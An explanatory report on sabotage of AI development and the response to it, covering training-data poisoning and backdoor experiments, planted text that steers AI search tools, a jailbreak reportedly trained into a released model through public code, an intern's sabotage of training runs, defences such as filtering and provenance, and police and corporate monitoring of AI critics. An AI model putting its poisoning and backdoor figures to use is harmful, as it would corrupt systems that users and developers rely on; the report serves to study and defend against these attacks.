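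No developer has publicly reported that Poison Fountain damaged a model. This is only weak evidence that it has failed, because companies have little reason to announce such damage and might not recognise its cause. If they found the corrupted text while cleaning their data, they would probably just delete it.

The project might also harm people it isn't aimed at. Universities and small companies depend more on public datasets and filters than the largest developers do. TechRadar's *The Poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, an opinion piece, argues that the big companies clean their data thoroughly, so the harm may fall on narrower systems used in hospitals and banks. The concern is reasonable, though the piece gives no example.

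### Artists' tools and planted search results

Many more people use tools that protect their own pictures. Glaze changes an image slightly, so that people see little difference but a model trained on it has trouble copying the artist's style. Nightshade, from the same group of researchers, alters images so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. In its creators' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt how an image generator responded to a particular prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release.

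Glaze is a defence. Nightshade is harder to classify, because it is designed to harm a model, but the harm depends on the developer taking an artist's work without permission. A company that trains only on images it has permission to use faces little risk from it. In *Warning*, Nover describes data poisoning as a kind of cyberattack but presents Nightshade as a way for copyright holders to defend themselves. Poison Fountain's text protects no one's work, since its developer generates it only to do damage. A website owner who uses it to punish a crawler for ignoring a request to stay away has a motive closer to the artists'.

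Neither tool gives reliable protection. Later researchers weakened such alterations with simple steps such as enlarging the image, and developers can adapt their training. Website owners can also block crawlers, which keeps their work out of a model without harming the model. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, an internet services company, had chosen to do so.

Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares data poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. The hotel workers are the better comparison, because data poisoning works only if the developer fails to notice it and Poison Fountain's organisers hide their names, whereas Parks broke a law openly and accepted arrest.

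Another Reddit forum, r/PoisonAI, is unconnected with Poison Fountain and had 34,000 users by August 2026. Its members post absurd stories for AI search tools to repeat. In June an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely reported that Donald Trump had died, according to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026). The model had summarised false pages it looked up, and was not itself damaged.

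Planting false search results takes far less effort than poisoning a model. Researchers at Cornell Tech added about 13 words to the search results that AI research tools retrieved, and the tools then mentioned a fictional product in 38 to 51 per cent of their answers (Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026)). The effect lasts only while the planted text stays online and the tool keeps finding it. Such pranks can mislead users and embarrass a company, but they do not interrupt the training of its next model.

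### The 250-document experiment

Poison Fountain's supporters rely on an experiment that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text was proportional to the model's size, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and repeated each run three times.

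From the poisoned documents, the models learned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. They produced gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase and otherwise worked normally. The researchers chose gibberish because it was harmless and easy to measure.

The attack worked reliably at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models much harder to poison.

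*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, but the experiment showed only that larger and smaller models were about equally vulnerable to the same number of poisoned documents. The paper also cites a study of 24 models that supports the claim better, because the larger models picked up harmful behaviour faster from small amounts of poisoned data.

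Nobody knows whether 250 poisoned documents would also be enough for the most capable models that the public uses, which are far larger than the experiment's 13-billion-parameter model. A more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code for one particular customer, might need more documents. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether a developer's crawlers would collect them or its filters would remove them.

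The figure of 250 is also a poor guide to Poison Fountain's chances. A backdoor needs few documents because they all reinforce the same link between a trigger and a response. Poison Fountain's errors vary from page to page and share no trigger, so they would have to outweigh a huge number of correct examples to make a model worse at programming in general. The amount needed therefore probably grows with the training data.

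### From a web page to a finished model

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a public web page would end up in training data, which the 2025 experiment did not cover. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted the comments into stored copies of pages and ran the copies through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open dataset.

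Out of every 100,000 pages in their sample, about 3,400 had a comment section. The planted comment survived conversion to plain text on about 2,440 of them, and about 130 of those remained after filtering. Each attempt therefore had roughly a 0.13 per cent chance of success, and getting 250 documents into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. But the simulation left out the spam filters and moderators that real websites have, so an attacker would probably need more attempts.

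They also trained small models on text that praised one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of its training data. It preferred the praised brand in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. The researchers then gave both models instruction tuning, a later stage of training on example conversations that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After that, the poisoned model preferred the brand in 54.0 per cent of tests and the clean model in 51.3 per cent.

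More of the effect survived in smaller models, which suggests that this kind of poisoning might fade further in large commercial models. However, a model with 1.3 billion parameters is still small, and a mild preference for a brand may be easier to train away than a backdoor. Earlier researchers found that some backdoors survive both instruction tuning and safety training.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, which let users get round the model's safety rules. This is the best-known claim that someone changed a released model through public data, though it is unrelated to efforts to stop AI. They cite an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

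### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had sabotaged ByteDance's AI training, affecting more than 8,000 chips and costing the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project, but called the rumoured losses seriously exaggerated. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. It also said the intern had worked in its advertising technology team and, contrary to some reports, had no experience in its AI Lab.

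ByteDance's later lawsuit is consistent with its account, though the company had an interest in playing down the damage. In November 2024 the state-owned *Legal Weekly* reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. If each chip cost $2 an hour, $1.1 million would pay for 8,000 chips for just under three days. To lose $10 million, the least that "tens of millions" could mean, all 8,000 would have had to do useless work for 26 days. The company may have claimed less than it lost, since a student probably couldn't pay $10 million. No ruling on its claims has been widely reported.

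According to the company's internal notice, the intern altered code to disrupt his team's training runs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. Reports say he had denied responsibility and blamed someone else. There is no sign that he opposed AI. That December he won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, as lead author of a paper on generating images.

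If ByteDance's account is right, the interference went on for weeks. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so a team whose results get worse will usually look for its own mistakes first. CLODO's members, who described themselves as computer workers, claimed to plant bugs, which also relied on sabotage being hard to tell from ordinary error. An intern with ordinary access could therefore waste more of a developer's work than vandals who damage its offices.

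### Two kinds of aggrieved insider

Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, describes two kinds of insider who might turn to sabotage or violence. One is a worker whom AI has replaced or whose skills it has devalued. The other is an AI researcher who comes to believe they have helped build something catastrophic that nobody in charge will stop.

Veilleux-Lepage's main recent example for the displaced worker is a fire that destroyed a huge warehouse in Ontario, California, in April 2026 and caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors allege that a man who worked there started it and filmed himself complaining about his pay. The man did not mention AI, and Veilleux-Lepage accepts that this is not strictly an AI case. The fire shows how much damage an aggrieved insider can do, but it is not evidence that losing work to AI leads people to sabotage.

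Most people who lose work to AI have no access to the companies that develop it. A translator or illustrator might damage an employer's files, but not a training run. Contractors who write or grade training examples come closest to having both a motive and access. Many are poorly paid, and some may be teaching a model to do their own job. They could easily give deliberately bad answers, though developers usually compare several people's answers, partly to catch careless work.

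There is even less evidence for the researcher acting from conscience. Several senior people have resigned from leading AI companies over safety, but Veilleux-Lepage knows of none who committed or planned violence. Poison Fountain's organisers would be the nearest example if they really work for AI companies, but they have tried to poison data through public websites, and nobody has accused them of misusing their access at work.

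He gives two reasons why such a person might choose sabotage rather than leak documents as Edward Snowden did. A leak helps only if the public learns of the danger and forces a change in time, and this person thinks it is too late for that. The harm this person fears would also be irreversible. But it is unclear how sabotage would help, since the company could probably resume from a checkpoint and its competitors would keep working. A researcher who thought even a short delay was worthwhile might still try.

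So far, worried employees have mostly spoken out. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let them raise safety concerns publicly without retaliation. Such whistle-blowing may break a confidentiality agreement, but it leaves the company's equipment, data and models intact. It also gives people who have lost faith in their managers an alternative to sabotage. Treating whistle-blowers and saboteurs as one "insider threat" would discourage whistle-blowing without doing much to prevent sabotage.

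The ByteDance intern fits neither type of insider that Veilleux-Lepage describes. His alleged grievance could have arisen in any laboratory where colleagues compete for expensive equipment. Current evidence gives developers more reason to worry about this kind of resentment than about either of those types.

### Filtering data and recording its origin

Developers already filter training data to remove spam and duplicates, but a filter for poison has to find a few bad documents among a great many good ones. Suppose 250 of 250 million documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. It will remove 225 poisoned documents and about 2.5 million good ones. Checking all of these by hand, at a minute each, would take one person more than 20 working years. The developer can instead delete them unread, since it can usually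 spare 1 per cent of its data. To get 250 poisoned documents past the filter, the attacker would then need to plant about 2,500.

It may be optimistic to assume that a filter would catch 90 per cent of poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones in a set of mathematics problems and tested several kinds of filter, including a language model that judged each example. Most of the configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. These were meant to make a model reveal private data, though, and crude nonsense should be easier to spot.

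Provenance, a record of where each document came from and when, helps where the text itself looks innocent. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the rest of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page over time to see what strangers have added. However, much useful writing on the internet is in discussions, and a developer that trusts only established publishers would lose a lot of it. The loss would be greatest for languages with little text online, though their data is also easier to poison because a small amount of planted text makes up a larger share of it.

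Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed nonsense but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

### Approval, access logs and tests

Filters don't stop someone who can change the data or code after the data has been cleaned. Two-person approval requires a colleague to agree to any change to an important dataset, the training code or a running job. A lone saboteur must then deceive or recruit a colleague. This slows work, because AI researchers run many small experiments and often change their code several times a day. If every change needs approval, reviewers may start approving changes without reading them. A developer can limit the rule to its largest training runs and give interns and contractors access only to their own projects.

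Access logs record who changed what and when. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping them in a form that nobody can secretly alter, since a saboteur may have the technical skill to erase the evidence. Logs help investigators find the culprit afterwards, but they can stop a campaign lasting weeks only if someone checks them during it. Detailed logs also let managers see who read a document that later reached a journalist, so employees with safety concerns may fear the logs unless the company limits who can search them and for what purpose.

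Tests of the finished model catch some kinds of tampering much better than others. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Someone who wants to stop AI would most likely attempt sabotage, and ordinary performance tests should reveal it if it is serious enough to matter. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger that the testers do not know. Researchers are working on ways to look for hidden behaviour in a model's weights, but Banerjee and Aarne consider these methods underdeveloped. They also recommend monitoring models in use, in case the tests miss something.

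Finding contaminated data late can be expensive. If a training run on 100,000 chips costs $200,000 an hour, going back to a checkpoint from ten days earlier wastes $48 million of computing. A developer that records which data it used each day can choose the latest checkpoint from before the contamination. Without that record, it may have to start again or release a model that it cannot fully trust.

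## How governments and companies have responded

American police and intelligence agencies have responded to opposition to AI partly by collecting information about people who express it. AI companies also watch for threats to their staff, and at least one monitors protests. The attacks of April 2026 showed that the danger is real, but nearly all the angry speech that these agencies and companies can search comes from people who will never hurt anyone.

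### Reports on "anti-tech violent extremism"

In May 2026 WIRED described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into...*, a growing number of these reports seem to link anger about AI with possible domestic terrorism. WIRED noted that the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism" does not appear in any public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism.

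The label has no public definition, so outsiders can only infer what it covers from the cases agencies discuss under it. The New York police's counter-terrorism bureau cited the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly leads a group with extreme beliefs about AI. Investigators have linked the group to several killings, but these are a weak example of violence against AI because the victims were a landlord, a border patrol agent and the parents of one of the group's associates. Several fusion centres also tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres.

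Much of the published material is forecasting. The New York bureau wrote that a "chaotic atmosphere" created by AI over the next five years might lead to large protests, unrest and anti-tech violence. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* reports that analysts in Western Pennsylvania warned that foreign states, criminals and environmental extremists might target data centres. The analysts added that the same groups might use data centres to mine cryptocurrency or to reach American data through front companies. Operators cannot do much with such a broad warning, because arson, fraud and espionage each call for a different defence.

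A bulletin from Virginia said anti-government extremists might carry out surveillance or "pre-operational planning" around technology sites. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports that the suspicious behaviour listed in these documents included taking photographs, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations. Both an arsonist and a local journalist might do all of these things.

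### The Philadelphia bulletin

In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia police, sent an alert to agencies across the country. The centre's analysts judged that violent extremists, from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. They also acknowledged "a lack of specific information" on plans to attack any in the Philadelphia area. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) describes the alert at length, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported on it.

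Their evidence was mostly online posts.

| What the analysts cited | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| A post on an anarchist blog urging a "Butlerian Jihad" against AI | It named no target, and the phrase comes from the *Dune* novels |
| An unnamed user who wanted to "burn down" data centres | Such exaggeration is common online |
| A Facebook meme about a moral duty to sabotage data centres | Other copies circulate without reference to any real site |
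| Comments under that meme about a proposed Amazon data centre as a "potential target" | No reported sign of preparation |
| An online discussion of magnets, explosives and electromagnetic pulse weapons | Some of the ideas come from films |

The comments about the Amazon site are the most serious item because they concern a particular place. Police had good reason to find out who wrote them and whether the writers meant what they said.

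The analysts' list of warning signs is harder to defend. It included small acts of vandalism, which are crimes and might precede something worse, but also calls for boycotts, more disruptive protests and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Higher bills are one of the main complaints of the lawful campaigns. People criticise them in almost every town with a proposed data centre, so this sign cannot help police find the town where someone is planning an attack.

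Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that the analysts were treating legitimate political concerns as a breeding ground for something sinister. In a similar case in 2010, Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

A police spokesman replied that the centre respects lawful protest and that its assessments provide "situational awareness" without treating protected speech as criminal. This defence is fair for a bulletin that only prompts operators to check their locks, but less convincing for one sent to police across the country. An officer who has read that complaints about bills are a warning sign may treat the next person who complains as a suspect.

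The analysts had warned of attacks on data centres near Philadelphia. Four months later, someone shot at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a councillor. The analysts were right that violence was coming, but not about the target or the place, and there is no public sign that their alert helped to protect Gibson.

### What the rules say about speech

The FBI and DHS set a narrower standard in their joint reports on domestic terrorism, where they define a domestic violent extremist as someone who pursues political or social goals at least partly through unlawful force or violence. They add that advocacy, activism, strong rhetoric or a general philosophical acceptance of violence may not amount to violent extremism on its own, and that the Constitution may protect it. Most of the posts in the Philadelphia bulletin fall into these potentially protected categories. The FBI told Gizmodo that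 it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other crimes.

This standard leaves two gaps. The word "may" gives analysts some discretion, and the definition covers whom they can call an extremist but not whose posts they can read. A separate federal regulation bars police from storing information about a person's political views or activities in federally funded intelligence databases unless the information relates directly to a crime and they reasonably suspect that person of involvement. A bulletin that quotes unnamed internet users can probably avoid this restriction because it does not open a file on anyone.

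Police officers, guards and members of the public file suspicious activity reports about people whose behaviour might precede a crime. Android Authority reports that at least one regional fusion centre listed photographing a data centre as an example of such behaviour. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, calls the reports "incredibly unreliable" and says they often describe vague or innocent behaviour and let officers see what they want to see. A US Senate subcommittee reached a similar view in 2012. It reviewed 13 months of fusion centres' reports to the Department of Homeland Security and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat, though the centres may have improved since then.

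Monitoring public meetings raises the same problem. Police have a reason to know when a tense vote is due, since the shots at Gibson's house came days after he spoke in favour of a data centre. They need a date and an address, but not a record of who spoke against the project. People who think the police are recording names may stay away from the hearing, one of the few places where they can object in person.

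### American strategy and Europol's categories

Civil liberties groups are more worried because of the political direction the agencies have received. In September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-7, directing them to investigate political violence, focusing on groups whose views it describes as "anti-Americanism" or "anti-capitalism". In May 2026 his adviser Sebastian Gorka released a counter-terrorism strategy that, in Gizmodo's summary, lists violent left-wing extremists, drug cartels and Islamist terrorists as the main threats to the country.

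These priorities are a poor match for the range of people who oppose AI. Anarchists who burn building sites would count as left-wing extremists, but people across the political spectrum object to data centres, and the Philadelphia analysts also worried about white supremacists. Nothing published about the attacks on Altman's and Gibson's homes shows that either attacker was on the left. An agency that looked mainly for anti-capitalists could collect a lot of lawful speech and still miss both attackers.

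Europol, the European Union's police agency, focuses mostly on crimes. Its annual terrorism report sorts attacks and arrests reported by member states into categories such as jihadist, right-wing, and left-wing and anarchist. A 2017 EU directive defines terrorism as certain serious crimes committed for certain aims, such as seriously intimidating a population. Its preamble excludes expressing radical or controversial views in public debate. Under this system, an anarchist arson attack on a data centre could count as terrorism, unlike a speech opposing it.

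The European approach has its own weaknesses. Police in one country may classify a fire as terrorism when police in another would call it ordinary arson, so the totals are hard to compare. Counting past attacks also gives little warning of the next one, which is why Europol's reports discuss extremist propaganda too.

### Monitoring by companies

Technology companies had begun to spend more on security before the attacks of 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* reports that 38.1 per cent of technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 26.8 per cent in 2021. Liferaft, which sells social media monitoring to large companies, said online threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026 and fell somewhat in June. These figures need independent confirmation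 because Liferaft has a commercial interest in them.

Anthropic's monitoring system has received the most attention. In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw, who had written WIRED's article on the police documents, reported in *The American Prospect* that the company was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He called it a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not respond to his questions, but its job advertisements and public statements by its staff describe parts of the system.

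Anthropic's job advertisement for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* lists activism among the global threats to track, along with terrorism, crime, insider risk and hostile states. It leaves assessing potentially dangerous individuals to a separate team. An earlier advertisement, for a *Protective Intelligence Specialist*, describes a role investigating "persons of interest" and judging how credible and severe each threat is. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that this process lets the company "catch escalation patterns early", and that it was already tracking several of the people it later reported to police.

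Boguslaw also found a podcast in which a security manager at Anthropic described how the company follows protests. A monitoring service called Samdesk warned his team about an hour ahead that protesters had moved a demonstration forward, and the team took visiting executives into their hotel through a service entrance, which did the protesters no harm. The Common Dreams headline *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* is stronger than the evidence supports, since nothing published shows that Anthropic keeps files on peaceful campaigners. But the advertisement lists "activism" without limiting it to violent activism, and Anthropic has not said publicly what it records about protesters or how long it keeps those records. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it would not stop a company from keeping files on peaceful campaigners.

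The known threats against Anthropic suggest that monitoring activists would miss most of the people who make such threats. The Wall Street Journal describes the first three cases in the table. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the fourth, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up' Its US HQ* describes the fifth.

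| Date in 2026 | What the person allegedly did | Reason given | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Slipped into the lobby and said an executive was "going to be killed" | Said he needed to warn someone | No arrest |
| April | Posted a threat to skin employees' children | Alleged theft of his work | No arrest |
| June | Threatened to come to the office with a pistol | Wanted a refund | Anthropic told the police |
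| 14 August | Told Claude, the company's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and named the chief executive as his target | Said he was joking | No arrest or charge by early September |
| 24 November | Told Claude he would blow up the headquarters | Frustrated with Claude's answers | Police in South Korea found no explosives; charges under review |

The reports do not connect any of these people with a campaign against AI. Only the man who complained about stolen work had a grievance that many campaigners share. Most of the others were angry customers or said they were joking, and the company learned of them because they contacted it or typed threats into its product.

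Reading customers' chatbot conversations raises a different privacy question from watching public protests. Anthropic scans chats for threatening content and passes the more serious ones to human reviewers, who can go to the police, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published a threshold for referring a chat.

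Its handling of referrals also seems to vary. It did not report the August threat, made on a Friday afternoon, until the following Tuesday morning, and according to Boguslaw it declined to show the police the messages. In November it sent the messages to the FBI. The delay of almost four days in August is hard to explain if the threat was urgent, and even if it wasn't, the police needed the man's actual words to judge how serious he was.

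AI companies face pressure to report too much to the police. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told *The San Francisco Standard* that they risk heavy liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not warning police about the user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The lawsuit says the company had identified the shooter's account eight months earlier. Goldman thinks that as the public grows more hostile to AI companies, the companies will report some people who should never have been suspects.

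Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. Boguslaw also argues that this would give AI companies more access to police intelligence and more influence over whom agencies regard as a threat. The designation could improve protection against real attacks, so its merits depend largely on what information the companies would receive and whether it would cover lawful critics.

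### Why broad screening fails

Suppose that 100 million people criticise AI and that 100 of them are dangerous. Suppose also that an agency has a test that correctly classifies 99 per cent of dangerous people and 99 per cent of harmless people. These numbers are invented, and no real test of who will turn violent is anywhere near that accurate.

The test flags 99 of the 100 dangerous people. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,999,900, or about a million people, so only about one flag in 10,000 is right. Checking every flag at one hour each would take more than 550 investigators a full year, and an hour would rarely be enough to clear someone.

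Even a better test would mostly flag harmless people, because dangerous people are so rare among critics. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 10,000, it would still flag about 10,000 harmless people, and roughly one flag in 100 would be correct.

A flag would only be a reason for police to look more closely, and nobody would arrest a million people because of one test. The closer look would need a different kind of evidence, such as a purchase, a journey or a plan. The agency would also still hold a list of a million people whose only known connection with violence was an error in the test.

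Suppose the agency instead tests only 1,000 people, all reported for making a specific threat or preparing an attack, and 20 of them are dangerous. The same test flags about 20 dangerous people and 10 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are correct. But this method misses the 80 dangerous people whom nobody reported. Broad screening would flag nearly all of them, along with a million harmless people.

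### Starting from signs of intent

In threat assessment, investigators begin with a person who has done something worrying and look for a target, a worsening grievance, access to weapons and signs of preparation. They also look for things that might hold the person back, such as family, work or treatment. In a job advertisement, Anthropic asks for experience with one such method, the WAVR-21, a guide to assessing the risk of violence at work.

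People who threaten violence and people who commit it are often not the same people. A 1999 study for the US Secret Service by Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or nearly done so. Fewer than a tenth had directly threatened the target or told the police, but many had told someone else, such as a relative or colleague. A chatbot company that searches for explicit threats will therefore find many people who are joking or venting, and may miss someone who is quietly planning an attack.

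Earlier cases point to the same sources of warning. A member of the public reported Seth Pendley's vague but worrying posts on a militia forum before the FBI knew of his plan to bomb an Amazon data centre, and David Kaczynski recognised his brother's writing. Thousands of peaceful campaigners share Daniel Moreno-Gama's fear of human extinction, but his weeks of preparation, if prosecutors are right about them, would have set him apart, and his parents' concern about his mental health might have too. Each of these warnings depends on someone being willing to speak up. Campaign members are well placed to notice when another member starts to talk about weapons, but they are less likely to call the police if they believe the police suspect the whole campaign.

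### The dispute over securitisation

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde popularised the idea of securitisation in 1998. They argued that leaders who present an issue as a threat to survival can justify measures the public would otherwise reject. Critics of the police reports think this is happening with data centres. They argue that councils and voters should settle disputes about bills and water, and that calling such a dispute a potential source of terrorism gives one side an unfair advantage.

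Supporters of early monitoring can point out that attackers had already fired on one home and firebombed another. Plots become harder to stop once someone has a weapon, and some attackers tell nobody. Supporters could also say that the public often doesn't hear about successful prevention, because agencies rarely publish how they found a suspect. These are good reasons to investigate specific leads early, but weaker reasons to collect criticism in bulk, because no public case shows that reading critics' lawful posts led police to someone about to attack an AI target.

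Lubrano and Abrams recommend protecting likely targets and dealing with the grievances behind the anger. An advantage of protection is that nobody has to predict who will attack. Backup power, for example, works equally well whether an anarchist, a burglar or a storm cuts the supply. But guarding every councillor would be too expensive, and protecting one site can send an attacker to another.

Addressing grievances has limits too. Cheaper electricity would not reassure someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction, and some attackers will reject any compromise. Governments may also worry about appearing to reward violence. They can reduce that risk by acting through ordinary votes and hearings, where the law-abiding majority of opponents has already made the same demands. The strongest reason to address the complaints is that many are justified, whether or not doing so prevents an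 attack.

Even with protection and political reform, police will still need to find a small number of people, and specific warnings are the best way to do so. The Philadelphia analysts could have left the complaints about electricity bills out of their bulletin and passed on only the comments about the Amazon site, which were most of what was useful in it.

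## Explanations of who turns to violence, tested on the cases

To find the few people who might attack AI companies, police would need to know how those people differ from other critics. Two political scientists have proposed explanations of anti-technology violence. Mauro Lubrano, of the University of Bath, studies people who want to destroy modern technology altogether. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, studies when the harm AI does might lead to violence.

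### The cases side by side

| Attacker | Resources | Target | Stated grievance | Harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–17 | Bands with hammers who knew the trade | Textile machines, mill owners | Low pay, lost work | Nearly 1,000 frames in three months; an owner killed | Hangings; shearing frames still spread |
| Swing rioters, 1830–32 | Crowds of labourers | Threshing machines, farms | Low wages, lost winter work | 514 machines attacked in half a year | Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage |
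| Sterling Hall bombers, 1970 | Three convicted men and a suspected fourth; a van bomb | Army mathematics centre | Vietnam War | One dead, four hurt | Centre scarcely damaged |
| Kaczynski, 1978–95 | One man with home-made bombs | Scientists, computer shops, businessmen | Industrial technology as a whole | Three dead, 23 injured | Died in prison; research continued |
| CLODO, 1980–83 | Small secret group | Computer offices | Surveillance, employers' power | About 30 million francs in the worst attack | Never caught; computing spread |
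| SHAC, 1999–2014 | Public campaign with many supporters | Huntingdon and the firms serving it | Animal testing | Threats, damaged homes and cars | Lenders and insurers left; Huntingdon survived |
| ELF cell, Seattle, 2001 | A few arsonists | University plant research | Genetic engineering | Much of a building destroyed | Rebuilt within about four years |
| ITS, from 2011 | Small group with parcel bombs | Scientists | Nanotechnology, scientific progress | Two professors injured in its worst confirmed attack on scientists | Research continued |
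| ByteDance intern (accused), 2024 | Ordinary access to code | His team's training runs | How the team shared its resources | Weeks of disrupted training | Dismissed and sued |
| Anarchist cell, Meudon, 2025 | Small cell, fire | AI campus under construction | Surveillance, war in Gaza | No published figure | No known delay |
| Vulkangruppe, Berlin, January 2026 | Unidentified attackers, fire | Cables near a gas power station | Fossil fuels, with AI among the causes | About 45,000 households lost power | No known effect on data centres |
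| Indianapolis gunman, April 2026 | A gun | Councillor's home | A data centre | 13 shots; nobody hurt | No arrest reported by June |
| Moreno-Gama (accused), April 2026 | One man with a petrol bomb | Altman's home, OpenAI's headquarters | Human extinction | Gate set alight; nobody hurt | Pleaded not guilty to state charges; no verdict as of July |

Apart from the machine-breakers and SHAC, these attackers were individuals or small groups with simple means. Their grievances have little in common. The table leaves out everyone who had the same grievances but did not attack, so it cannot show what made the attackers different. We can still use it to check whether their grievances and targets match what a theory predicts.

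### Lubrano's three threats and two tracks

In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) writes that anti-technology extremists believe technology threatens people's material, ontological and existential security. Material security concerns livelihoods, which people may lose through unemployment, exploitation or widening inequality. Ontological security is a person's sense of who they are and of being in control of their life. Existential security is the survival of humanity, nature or civilisation.

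Lubrano thinks AI has become a focus of this extremism partly because it touches all three. An illustrator might lose commissions to an image generator, feel that her skill no longer means anything, and fear that later systems will escape human control. AI is also a powerful symbol of technological change in general.

He divides the violence into two tracks. In the first, attackers target people who represent technology, such as executives and researchers, as propaganda of the deed, and one attack may inspire the next. In the second, which is more strategic, they target infrastructure. They see technology as a "mega-machine" whose parts depend on one another, so destroying a vital part might bring down the rest. The parts that seem vital change as technology develops, and now appear to include data centres.

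In August 2025 Lubrano warned in The National that data centres could become a target for extremists. The fire at Meudon three months later supports his warning, though Seth Pendley had already plotted to blow up an Amazon data centre in 2021.

Lubrano also argues that both tracks tend to escalate. There is some evidence of copying. Months before the attack on Altman's home, Moreno-Gama reportedly talked in a podcast interview about "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the UnitedHealthcare chief Brian Thompson. The Soufan Center found online messages supporting Altman's attacker, but far fewer than after Thompson's death. But escalation is not inevitable. CLODO stopped after less than four years, and Lubrano notes that ITS has become less active.

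### Veilleux-Lepage's accountability gap

Veilleux-Lepage sorts grievances about AI into three domains. The first, the economic order, includes lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the environmental harm done by data centres. The second, state and institutional power, includes surveillance, AI in warfare and governments' failure to regulate the technology. The third, the social and personal fabric, includes loneliness, loss of identity and direct injury, as when parents believe a chatbot contributed to their child's suicide.

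He argues that two features of AI make these grievances more dangerous. One is the accountability gap, meaning that no identifiable person is responsible for the harm. The other is the "tempo problem", meaning that companies introduce AI faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt, so people who are harmed have nowhere to take their complaints.

A made-up case shows how this might lead to an attack. Suppose software wrongly stops a man's disability payments. The clerk did not make the decision, the manager who bought the software has never heard of him, and the engineers work for another company. He appeals, but the rules for challenging such decisions are years out of date, and he hears nothing. He concludes that no official channel will help.

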